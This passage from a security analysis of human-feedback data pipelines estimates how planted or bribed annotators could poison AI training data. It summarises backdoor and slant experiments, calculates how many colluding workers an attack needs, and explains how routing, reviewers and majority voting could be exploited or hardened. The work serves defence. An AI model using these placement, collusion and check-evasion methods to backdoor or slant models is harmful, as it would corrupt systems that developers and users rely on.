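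Few of the postings seem to have attracted any workers, since they had filled fewer than 1% of the places they offered. Mehta and Deshkumar's counts of abusive postings are also inconsistent, with 35 in their six categories but 51 in their test of screening rules. None of the categories concerns annotation, so the study doesn't estimate how many annotators would take money to slant a rating.

It is still relevant because annotators are used to working for clients whose names they don't know, so a side job from another unnamed company might not seem odd to them. Vendors could search such sites for postings that mention their platforms or projects. Simple rules in the study flagged 52 postings with one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after classifying the same postings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

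### Low and unstable pay

Many annotators are short of money. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, cites research in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year and 22% had experienced homelessness. People in difficulty may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be lower. Vermes also describes "Jen", who had an Ivy League doctorate and relied on food stamps. She took a Mercor project at $55 an hour and learned from a group message two weeks later that it was over.

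A bribe is more tempting to somebody who can't pay the rent, but financial hardship barely helps identify which annotators would accept one. Suppose that one annotator in 1,000 would accept a bribe, that 86% are struggling financially, and that they are three times as likely to accept as the rest. The rate among struggling annotators would then be about 1.1 in 1,000, only slightly above the overall rate. A vendor that treated struggling annotators as suspects would insult most of its workforce and overlook people like Abouammo, who had a good job at Twitter.

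Job security may matter more than the hourly rate, and vendors control it. Leaving aside conscience and legal danger, a bribe has to exceed what the worker expects to lose:

expected loss = chance of getting caught × weekly earnings × weeks of work still expected

In an invented example, an annotator who earns $1,000 a week, expects another 50 weeks of work and has a 10% chance of getting caught would lose $5,000 in expected earnings by taking a bribe. With only two weeks of work left, the expected loss would be $200. This suggests that a vendor could make its annotators considerably more expensive to bribe by offering longer contracts, without having to ask about their debts.

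## Tracing how tasks reach workers

A planted or bribed annotator can affect a particular developer's model only while working on one of that developer's projects. The annotator's reach therefore depends largely on task routing, the rules that decide which annotator sees which project and item. Vendors publicly describe the early steps of routing, but information about later steps, such as how someone becomes a reviewer, comes only from annotators' accounts and a few research papers.

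### From the application to the invitation

Location is usually the first criterion for deciding which workers receive a task. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic project, Bai and colleagues invited only Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and held the site's "master" qualification. They had also tried the general and international pool, but spot-checks suggested that the data from that pool was considerably worse. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) drew its annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

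Language and skill further limit who can get a task. In 2024 Outlier's website listed jobs for fluent speakers of Lithuanian, Punjabi and Thai, among many other languages, according to Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary*. A planted worker who wanted the Lithuanian work would have to write good Lithuanian but would face few competitors. Scale told Reuters that its pay rates reflect skills, project details and location, as The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports. How it uses such facts to assign projects is not public.

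Mercor's *Software Engineering Expert* listing advertises a place in a standing pool of engineers rather than a specific job. An applicant sends a CV, confirms where they work from and takes an AI interview, which together take about 20 minutes. Mercor then verifies the applicant's background and adds them to the pool. When a project needs a particular skill, Mercor invites matching people to a separate listing that gives the rate, hours and client, and then decides whom to hire. The invitation may come within a week or after several months.

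If that listing names the client, a planted worker could turn down offers until one named the developer they were targeting. But Katya, the Mercor annotator in the 凤凰网 feature, never learned whose model she was training. Mercor may have changed its practice since, or the listing may only describe the client as something like "a leading AI lab". A developer can check this by asking Mercor for the invitation it sent to people on the developer's own project.

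Applicants can also improve their chances of an invitation by joining every pool they qualify for, as Mercor advises. According to Contrary Research, they can browse Mercor's open listings and filter them by fit, pay and date.

Frequent short contracts give a patient adversary many chances to work on the chosen developer's model. In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler (2026) describes doing 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. If one in eight contracts like hers trained that model, and each contract were an independent draw, someone with her record would have a 93% chance of landing at least one such contract, and the first would arrive after about three months on average. The one in eight is a guess. It would be far too high for a small developer but seems less far-fetched for OpenAI, Google or Meta, which often appear among the large vendors' clients.

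A malicious annotator who gets onto a platform could use referrals to bring in the rest of a group. Mercor offers members 20% of what each recruit earns, up to four times the recruit's hourly rate on their first job, so referring a $100-an-hour engineer pays at most $400. The offer doesn't guarantee the recruit a place on the referrer's project. Because Mercor pays for referrals, it must keep a record of who referred whom, which would be useful evidence if one of them turned out to be malicious.

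### Tests, queues and items

An invited annotator usually has to study the project's instructions before starting, and the project may disappear in the meantime. John, a British doctoral student who worked for Outlier, told AlgorithmWatch that he spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened (*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*). In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of training. A planted worker could also lose a lot of time this way.

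Passing the test does not guarantee any tasks. On Katya's second Mercor project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead. Everyone in the channel then raced to claim them while a progress bar counted down to zero. An Outlier annotator in Portugal described emails around one in the morning about tasks that were gone by breakfast. Some colleagues stayed up all night to claim them. A student in Germany got tasks about once a week.

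A crowded queue limits how much one planted worker can submit, but it limits an organised group much less. People who need the money give up when waiting no longer earns them enough, as bianet's communications specialist did after a little over two months. An adversary who cares only about the data can pay people to wait, and several people sharing an account could watch the queue around the clock. Open queues favour whoever has the most time to spare, which is a poor way to choose among annotators a vendor barely knows.

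Some projects assign items at random. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022), 324 people tried to provoke Anthropic's chatbots into harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. The researchers randomly assigned them to models with different safety measures and did not tell them which model they had. Annotators therefore could not choose a model, but 17,739 of the 38,961 conversations, about 46%, were with the model whose comparisons were used to train a reward model. Anyone who did a few dozen conversations had almost certainly contributed to the reward model's training data.

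Random assignment also offers little protection when annotators choose the subject, as they did on both Anthropic projects. A planted worker targeting one subject could have raised it in every conversation, then chosen between the two answers each time. Where the vendor supplies the item, as on OpenAI's Project Lily, the same worker would have to wait for the subject to come up. An assessor should therefore find out who writes the prompts before examining how the vendor assigns them.

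### Working out whose model it is

Vendors hide their clients behind code names, which at Outlier include Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun, according to AlgorithmWatch. Inc. reports that Scale has also said it set up Remotasks as a separate platform "to protect customer confidentiality".

Project names could still help an annotator tell expert work from cheaper work, though not one developer's work from another's. In the copy of Fowler's article on askhoma.pages.dev, she recalls that projects for experts typically had long names from dead languages.

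Vendors' client lists leak more easily than the identity of the client behind a particular project. AlgorithmWatch saw an internal document that listed Google as a client of Outlier, and a Californian court case mentions Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. An adversary could learn from these leaks which platform to join, but not which project to look for.

Annotators on a project often know more. In *Behind the Face of AI*, a short comic about their work as "human chatbots" in France, Clara and B (2026) write that they work through Outlier for a large social media company. They don't name it, but few companies fit the description. Katya's second project involved grading real users' conversations with a chatbot, many apparently by people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Details like these can narrow down which product it is, and an annotator who uses the same chatbot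 at home may recognise its style.

An annotator who works out who the client is can tell everyone else in a single post. By 2024 the Outlier forum on Reddit had 3,600 members. A developer could search such forums for its projects' code names and ask the vendor to change any that someone has linked to the developer.

For some managed pools, published reports identify both the employer and the developer it works for. SOMO, a research organisation, cites reports about GlobalLogic workers who improved Google's Gemini models and about staff at Covalen's Dublin offices who do AI training work for Meta. Someone who wanted to reach either developer would know which employer to approach.

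### Staying on the project

Projects often end before a planted worker could do much with them, and the worker can't know in advance how long one will last. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mimi, a television writer, heard for five weeks that her project was about to restart. But the Yandex team that bianet described lasted two years.

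The work doesn't always end when a project closes, though. Katya's third Mercor project was almost identical to her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to make the model fail. If the client was the same, someone who stayed on good terms with Mercor might have kept contributing to the same model under a new project name. An assessor should therefore ask how long people have worked on a client's data across all its projects, since a list of workers on the current project would make many of them look new.

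Vendors also remove people, mostly for slow or poor work, as far as annotators can tell. Chris, another writer in the 凤凰网 feature, noticed that colleagues who mentioned running over the time limit were sometimes gone the next day. New recruits replaced those who could not keep up. bianet found annotators who worried that they could lose their place over one badly rated task. Under these rules, a planted worker who is fast, follows instructions and slants only a few judgements could easily outlast an honest expert who takes too long.

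Identity checks may remove more of the people using someone else's account. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* describes five complaints that the privacy group noyb filed against Scale in October 2026. According to the complaints, Outlier workers had to submit identity documents and videos of their faces, and the platform repeated these checks without explanation. Scale calls the complaints unfounded and says that it disclosed its practices and that workers consented.

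Annotators have struggled to learn how Outlier makes its decisions. noyb has asked regulators to examine how the platform assigns tasks, and four workers who requested copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 received no answer. They wanted to find out, among other things, whether automated decisions affected them, according to a ChatGPT-written summary that Hetzscholdt (2026) posted as *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*. The research behind the complaints drew on about 35 interviews and 94 annotation manuals, according to the same summary. This sample is too small to show how Outlier treats its whole workforce, but a regulator could demand the rules it uses to assign tasks.

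### A few people do most of the work

The number of people on a project can be misleading, because some do far more of the work than others. The most useful figures from AI developers date from 2022 and include those in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which covers InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A more recent example from outside the large developers is *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project to label emotion and bias in Icelandic blog comments.

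| Source | People | How they shared the work |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | about 20 prolific workers in a larger pool | the 20 produced about 80% of the data |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | about 50 produced about 80% of the conversations |
| Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 | 2.5% each, if they shared it equally |
| *Hotter and Colder* | 170 | mean 113.7 annotations, median 27.5 |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 3,603 | median 26 conversations, maximum 249 |

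On the red-teaming project, the 50 busiest people averaged about 620 conversations each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The amount of data an adversary could reach through one planted worker would therefore depend heavily on which group that worker ended up in.

Anthropic's earlier project shows how someone could get into the busy group and stay there. Bai and colleagues evaluated only the 20 or so most prolific workers, and judged them mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. They kept working with those they liked, invited them to a Slack channel, and banned a few others for very poor data. They did not filter workers by how they chose between answers. When they later compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with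 the 50% expected by chance.

A planted worker who wrote quickly and well would have had a good chance of joining that list, and a modest slant in their work would have been hard to tell from ordinary disagreement. But Anthropic was then running a research project with a handful of trusted freelancers, and its current methods may be very different.

Ouyang and colleagues gave annotators between four and nine answers to rank for each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one annotator could add 36 comparisons to the training data by ranking the answers to a single prompt. The same annotators also carried out the main evaluations of the finished models. OpenAI used a second group, who had produced none of the training data, to check whether the results depended on the first group's preferences.

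The two datasets from 2025 suggest that work is still unevenly spread, though less so in the larger one. The busiest annotator in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* did nearly ten times as many conversations as the median annotator. But half of the 3,603 annotators did at least 26 conversations each, so the busiest one supplied at most about 0.5% of the total. In *Hotter and Colder*, people dropped out, and the tasks at the end of the sequence received fewer annotations. Anyone who persisted presumably supplied a larger share of the annotations on those tasks. The paper recommends presenting the tasks in random order, which would spread the missing annotations evenly.

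Comparable figures for commercial projects in 2026 are not public. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that OpenAI described InstructGPT's annotators but gave no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists who completes the data as an open question in the field.

Bonuses may be making the imbalance worse. According to The Straits Times, Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for the research collective DiPLab, said the platform had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That is about one task every seven minutes without sleep. The offer favours people who rush and accounts that several people share, and whoever collects the bonus has supplied 200 items in a day. There is less evidence that vendors route extra work to people with high ratings. Bai and colleagues did something similar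 in 2022, and Mercor says projects may grow or shrink depending partly on performance, but neither Mercor nor Outlier has publicly explained how a rating affects the next offer.

### Why a reviewer matters more

One reviewer can affect many people's work because reviewing is usually much faster than writing. If a rubric takes four hours to write and 20 minutes to check, one full-time reviewer can check the work of 12 full-time writers.

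A dishonest reviewer can also skew a dataset without adding any false items. Suppose 1,000 honest comparisons on a political question split evenly between two kinds of answer. If the reviewer rejects one in five of the comparisons that favour the first kind, 400 remain against 500, and the client receives data with a 56% majority for the second kind. Checks on the annotators would find nothing wrong, because every comparison is somebody's sincere opinion.

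If a vendor removes annotators whose work reviewers reject, a dishonest reviewer can push out those who disagree with slanted answers and lead the rest to think the client wants such answers. Honest annotators would then produce more of the slanted data themselves.

Other reviewers may not find such decisions odd. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read 1,000 red-teaming conversations, the reviewers and the original annotators often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement on a five-point scale was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. But a vendor that keeps records can compare each reviewer's rejections with those of colleagues on similar items, and it has far more to compare for a reviewer who handles thousands of items than for an annotator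 who handles 30.

The rules for becoming a reviewer are not public. Since OpenAI's reviewers are contractors too, a vendor may choose them from among people who began as annotators. If it chooses them for speed, approved work and good writing, as Anthropic did for its select list, a planted worker could qualify through months of honest work, with the vendor paying them in the meantime. An assessor should ask how many reviewers the project has, how the vendor chose them and how many items each has decided on. Reviewers should get the most thorough checks, which need not cost much because there are far fewer reviewers than annotators.

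### Forty people or ten thousand

A project with more than 10,000 contractors, like some of OpenAI's, has to recruit constantly, replace people who leave and accept many workers whom nobody at the vendor knows. Someone with ordinary qualifications and a few months to spare could probably get onto one. Whether they stayed would depend mostly on how fast they worked and whether the queue happened to have tasks for them.

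Getting onto a team like InstructGPT's would have been much harder. OpenAI chose only about 40 people, using a screening test that largely measured how well applicants agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and the ranking of answers. The researchers then worked closely with the team and answered questions in a shared chat room. An applicant might have imitated the researchers' judgement during the test and departed from it later, but a researcher could have noticed the change on such a small team.

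An adversary would also gain far more by getting someone onto the small team. One person on a team of 40 is the same share of the workers as 250 people on a project of 10,000, and it would be very hard to place 250 people on one project without a shared device, payment account or referral exposing some of them. An adversary with a single excellent candidate would do better to aim for the small team, and one with many mediocre candidates would have to settle for the large project.

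A large project may consist of many small ones. Mercor divides its simulated offices into separate teams, one of which was called "Management Consulting World No. 133". Language and subject divide the work further. A client with 10,000 annotators may have only a dozen who can write about medicine in Lithuanian, and a planted worker among them would be in much the same position as one on a very small project. A client should therefore ask for headcounts by language and subject, and the share of items supplied by the busiest person in each group.

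## Estimating how much of a dataset planted workers could supply

Planted workers achieve little if they can't supply enough data to change the model. An assessor can estimate their reach from the poisoning rate an attack would need and the number of items one person can produce. The number of items is simple to calculate, but the poisoning rates come from experiments on models much smaller than those leading developers now sell, so they are rough guides at best.

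### What poisoned comparisons have done in experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator on Anthropic's 2022 project. They used the comparisons in which annotators had chosen the more harmless of two answers. In some of these, they added a secret trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They aimed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger, which in this case was complying with harmful requests.

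Rando and Tramèr used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 items, was enough to damage the reward model. The smaller reward model normally scored the harmless answer higher about 73% of the time. With the trigger in the prompt, this fell to about 43%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall even when they altered 10% of the data, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would not have noticed the damage.

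The finished chatbot was much harder to change. The backdoor survived the full training process only when Rando and Tramèr altered about 5% of the comparisons, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Altering 3% worked in two special cases. When they ran the final stage of training over the data twice, the backdoor appeared but was weaker. When they altered only conversations about murder, the backdoor worked on that topic but barely spread to others. They suggest that the training tolerates some poisoning because it already has to work with honest annotators who disagree.

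These thresholds apply to a project with few defences. A single annotator wrote each prompt and judged the answers, nobody checked for hostile labels, and the reward model and the chatbot were trained on the same prompts. Even so, Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. An assessor should also check which data the percentage covers. Their 5% is a share of the harmlessness comparisons only, and it falls to about 2.5% if the project's roughly 44,000 helpfulness comparisons are included.

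### Training without a reward model

Developers who train the chatbot directly on the comparisons most often use direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same harmlessness data to compare DPO with training through a reward model, on newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. With DPO, altering 1.5% of the comparisons made the smallest model give harmful answers to 92.8% of the test prompts that contained the trigger, and altering 2% raised this to 100%. With a reward model, poisoned comparisons alone had almost no effect, even at 5% of the total.

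That last result seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who got a backdoor through a reward model at 5%. They had also included the altered items in an earlier stage, in which the model learned from written examples, although they say the attack works without this. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned examples alone lost their effect once the model was trained on clean comparisons, but together with poisoned comparisons they produced the backdoor in the larger models. With DPO, altering 0.5% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse (about 22 items) and 1% of the comparisons was enough for a 100% success rate.

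An assessor may therefore find a tolerable number of doubtful accounts on both a written-demonstration project and a comparison project, and still underestimate the risk to a model trained on both. This added risk would require the two groups to be working together. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, as two unconnected adversaries would, the attacks did not reinforce each other.

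Developers can also train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this training involves no preference labels for an annotator to falsify. It does not help with expert work that has no checkable answer. None of the experiments described here poisoned a rubric, so they don't show how many false criteria would be too many.

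### Slanted answers

A secret trigger would not help a planted worker who wanted to promote a company or a political view. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to make FLAN-T5, a Google model, speak well or badly of six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The researchers added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to one dataset, about 1% of its size, and 2,000 to a smaller one, about 4.6%. By their own measure, 18 of the 24 attempts succeeded. Praise was easier to instil than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of its answers.

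This attacker had more power than most annotators, because Baumgärtner and colleagues wrote entirely new answers and marked them as preferred. An annotator who only ranks the model's own answers can favor a slant only when one of those answers happens to contain it. The experiment is a better guide to what annotators could do if they rewrite a chatbot's replies, as the clinicians on Prolific's project did. A developer would also quickly notice a chatbot that brought up Pfizer in nearly every answer, and the experiment does not show how much data a subtler slant would take.

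The poisoned items were also used both as examples for the chatbot to imitate and as training data for the reward model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers, it picked few slanted answers until those made up most of the choices. Buying demonstrations and comparisons from different vendors would therefore make this kind of attack harder.

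### How firm the thresholds are

Other published figures fall both below and above this range. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment that planted a backdoor through DPO with 0.5% of the comparisons and another that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which an attacker may have to add many poisoned comparisons.

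There may be no sharp threshold. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), results from the PoisonBench benchmark showed a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned comparisons and their effect. If so, each doubling of the share adds about the same amount, and the first few poisoned items do the most damage. Rando and Tramèr's reward model behaved roughly like this. Its accuracy with the trigger fell by 31 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and by only another 14 when the rate rose to 5%.

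An assessor should not treat any of these rates as a safe minimum either. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues show mathematically in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) that an attacker who chooses carefully which labels to falsify can achieve the same effect with fewer false labels. However, they assume an attacker who can see the entire labelled dataset, and an annotator normally sees only a small part of it.

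### Whether the share or the number matters

In at least some kinds of training, an attacker does not need to alter more documents to poison a larger dataset, so percentages can make large datasets look safer than they are. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, concludes that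 such attacks could be more feasible than people had believed.

Annotators write examples used later in training, rather than the web pages used at this early stage. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test at that later stage, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned to answer in German after a trigger once it had seen between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smaller set and 0.09% of the larger. One annotator writing six an hour could produce them in two days. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply this data, and that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web pages.

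Larger models do not seem to be safer from data poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, trained 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, with at most 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma-2 series. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, trained on sets with no more than 100 hostile articles about Joe Biden, became almost as biased against him as the test could measure. The models went through the data five times, which probably made the bias stronger.

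These small numbers may not apply directly to a commercial chatbot, because the behaviours were simple and later training on clean data weakened or removed many of them. In one test by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 corrective examples were enough to reduce the attack's success rate considerably. But those examples targeted the behaviour that the poisoning had produced, by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target the correction so precisely.

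For preference comparisons, it is still unclear whether an attack's effect depends on the share of poisoned comparisons or their number, because none of these experiments kept the number fixed while adding clean ones. Rando and Tramèr lean towards the share, because two passes over the data at 3% poisoning had a weaker effect than one pass at 5%, even though the model encountered poisoned items more often (about 2,550 times versus 2,130). This is only weak evidence, since training on the same item twice may have less effect than training on two different items.

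### From a poisoning rate to a number of people

Suppose that a dataset has *N* items, the attacker needs a poisoning rate of *p*, each planted worker supplies *w* items, and each alters a fraction *a* of them. A group of *n* workers then alters *nwa* items in total. Setting this equal to the *pN* items that the attacker needs gives

n = pN / (wa)

Rando and Tramèr's dataset, which has about 42,530 comparisons, is a convenient example because the thresholds come from it. If an annotator completes six comparisons an hour and works 20 hours a week for four weeks, *w* is 480. Six an hour is an assumed pace, chosen because annotators on that project talked with the chatbot before each choice.

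| Poisoning rate | What it did in an experiment | Items altered | Hours of work | Workers who alter everything | Workers who alter a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Damaged the reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | 213 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5% | Backdoored a small model through DPO (Sanderson and colleagues) | 638 | 106 | 2 | 6 |
| 3% | Backdoored a chatbot on a single topic (Rando and Tramèr) | 1,276 | 213 | 3 | 11 |
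| 5% | Backdoored a chatbot on any topic (Rando and Tramèr) | 2,127 | 354 | 5 | 18 |

Five people could therefore alter 5% of this dataset in a month if they falsified everything they submitted. Workers who altered only a quarter of their items would look much more like honest annotators, but the attacker would need 18 of them. The hours in the table cover only the altered items, so these more cautious workers would have to do four times as much work in total, which the vendor would pay them for.

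The result depends heavily on how fast people work. Someone who only reads two short answers and picks one might do 30 comparisons an hour, or 2,400 in the same month, and could supply 5% of the dataset alone. How long workers stay matters just as much, because those who stayed for four months could supply as much data as four times as many workers could in one month. This is another reason to ask how long people have worked on a client's data.

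The formula also assumes that every planted worker is already on the right project. If only one planted account in ten gets there, the attacker needs ten times as many accounts on average, or 50 instead of five and 180 instead of 18. If each of 50 accounts has an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability that at least five reach the project is only 57%. Raising it to 90% would take about 80 accounts. Placing so many accounts would greatly increase the risk of discovery, so the difficulty of reaching a chosen project may protect a client more than the size of its dataset does.

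### Attacks on a single subject

An adversary who cares about one subject needs to influence only the items on that subject. Suppose that 2% of the example dataset, or about 850 items, concerns a particular country. If the vendor assigns items at random, a planted worker will see only about ten of these in a month. Altering 5% of them would take five workers, the same number as for the whole dataset, because the number of items to alter and the number each worker sees both shrink by the same factor.

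But 5% of a subject's items may well be too few. In their experiment on murder, Rando and Tramèr altered 3% of the entire dataset. All of the altered items were on that topic, so they must have made up a much larger share of the conversations about it. If a slant on the country also required a large share of the relevant items, say 30%, the attacker would have to place about 27 workers under random assignment.

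Letting annotators choose their own subjects removes most of this protection. A planted worker who wrote about the country in every conversation would produce 480 items in a month. Added to 850 honest ones, these would make up 36% of the dataset's items about the country. Checking that subjects are spread evenly across annotators is therefore worthwhile, even when no individual supplies much of the total.

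### When the dataset grows with the workforce

The example dataset is a month's work for about 89 people. Larger projects usually produce more data, and if everyone does an equal amount, the number of items cancels out of the formula. The attacker then needs *pW*/*a* workers, where *W* is the size of the whole workforce. To supply 5% of the data with workers who alter every item they produce, the attacker needs two people on a team of 40 but 500 on a project of 10,000. If each worker altered only a quarter of their items, the attacker would need eight people on the smaller team or 2,000 on the larger project.

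By these numbers, a large project looks safe only if an attack's success depends on the share of comparisons that are poisoned. At the same pace, 10,000 annotators would produce 4.8 million comparisons in a month. If 2,127 poisoned comparisons were enough regardless of the number of clean ones, five planted workers could still supply them. The experiments don't settle whether this estimate or the share-based one is closer to the truth, and the two differ by a factor of 100.

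For written examples, there is evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the dataset, so an assessor would be unwise to be reassured by a large dataset. For comparisons, it seems reasonable to calculate both figures and treat the larger one as the optimistic case. Neither figure accounts for some annotators doing much more of the work than others.

### Several judgements on the same item

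Redundancy makes it harder for planted workers to decide the label of an item. Suppose that three people judge each comparison, the client keeps the majority's choice, and planted workers cast a share *s* of all the votes. If the vendor assigns the items at random, the planted workers have at least two of the three votes on the following share of items:

share of items won = 3s²(1 − s) + s³

When *s* is 5%, this comes to about 0.7%, or one item in 138. To win 5% of the items, the planted workers would have to cast about 13.5% of the votes. Because there are also three times as many votes as items, the attacker would need 36 people instead of five on the example dataset. For this protection, the client would have to pay for three judgements per item.

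The calculation assumes that honest annotators agree, so a single planted worker is always outvoted. On many questions they disagree, and one planted vote can decide the result. If honest opinion on a political question splits evenly, planted workers with 5% of the votes would raise their side's share of the final labels from 50% to 53.7% with three annotators per item, or to 52.5% with one. Majority voting protects items that have a clear answer, but it can slightly increase the attacker's influence on evenly contested ones. A client can avoid this increase by keeping all three votes, which also shows where annotators disagree.

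Planted workers could win many more items by colluding. The 0.7% figure assumes that they vote on the same item only by chance. If they could coordinate, they could put exactly two votes on each item they target, which is enough to win it. With 5% of the votes, they could then win up to 7.5% of the items, about ten times as many. One person who controls several accounts could do this wherever annotators pick their own items from a queue, and so could a team whose manager tells everyone how to vote.

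A vendor can keep the true figure closer to 0.7% by assigning items at random and by never giving the same item to accounts that share a device, payee or referrer. Rando and Tramèr suggest another precaution, which may be cheaper and which Anthropic's project did not try: having one annotator write the prompt and another judge the answers. The attack they describe needs control of both steps. If planted workers made up 5% of each group and the vendor paired people at random, a planted writer would be paired with a planted judge on only 0.25% of items. Separating the steps would not stop an annotator who simply prefers slanted answers, because that requires no special prompt.

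### Whether an adversary would choose this route

People who worry about poisoned models disagree about how much attention human feedback deserves. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* considers how someone might give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it skilfully advances that person's interests while hiding that it does so. The paper calls the human-feedback route "improbable". It argues that an attacker who provided the feedback personally, or with trusted allies, would have far too much work. Mechanical Turk workers would be hard to find and compromise because they are anonymous, and compromising them would probably leave a paper trail.

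His point about labour is sound if the attacker has to replace all the feedback. At six comparisons an hour, the example dataset would take one full-time person about three and a half years. But the 5% that produced a backdoor would take 354 hours, or about nine full-time weeks. Expert platforms also lack the protection of Mechanical Turk's anonymity, since journalists have repeatedly found and interviewed their annotators. The paper trail remains a strong objection to bribery, since anyone approached might report it. It is a weaker objection to planted workers, who are part of the plan from the start and whose only visible payments may be wages from the vendor.

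These objections do not refute Banerjee, because he is assessing a much more ambitious attack. He excludes models that merely drop their safeguards when given a password, which is close to what Rando and Tramèr produced. None of the experiments on comparisons created anything like a secret loyalty. For one of his other routes, he assumes that a sophisticated loyalty might take at least 100 times as much poisoned data as a simple backdoor. If the same ratio applied here, the attacker would need more comparisons than the example dataset contains.

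He also argues that attackers would wait because a model such as Claude 4 Opus was not capable enough to do much with a secret loyalty. Developers have since released much more capable models, so this argument is now less reassuring.

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, describes as a rough research note, lists outside actors, such as a foreign power with advanced hacking skills, among the possible attackers. Forethought is concerned that AI systems may eventually do most of the work of developing their successors, and that a system secretly loyal to an attacker could then pass its loyalty on to every later model. It expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI reaches the level of human experts in AI research. It wants work on defences to start earlier, partly because research may show that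 companies need to record all their training data, and they may have to start building the systems for this well in advance.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because Banerjee doubts one route, while Forethought warns about data poisoning in general and does not discuss annotators. A state that could break into a developer or vendor could alter the finished data after the last reviewer had approved it, without hiring anybody. Forethought also suspects that many companies could not reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed model for a tampered one, which would be easier than poisoning its data. Its warning is therefore at least as much a reason to protect stored data as to investigate the people who produce it.

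Planted annotators are a more realistic choice for a simple backdoor or a slant on one subject. An adversary could instead publish poisoned web pages, which requires no interview or identity check, but the developer might never collect those pages, and the extensive training that follows could remove their effect. Annotators' work enters near the end of training, so there is less later training that could undo its effect.

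## Spotting planted workers while they work

Vendors and clients also check annotators' work, because an identity check at sign-up can't show what someone will do on a project. They mix in questions with known answers, have reviewers read samples, time annotators, compare people's answers and look for linked accounts. Most of these checks are designed to find careless workers and cheats, and a patient planted worker who alters only a few items is much harder to catch.

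Some clients may also have fewer checks than they think. According to *How to check Tolokers*, a guide for clients of the crowdwork platform Toloka, the platform bans cheats, but each client has to set up the checks on its own projects.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Guessing, and errors across all subjects | Alterations on subjects without gold questions | An honest annotator loses access to the project |
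| Reviewer audits | Gibberish, AI-written text, ignored instructions | Plausible but slanted judgements | The client loses good data and the annotator may lose pay |
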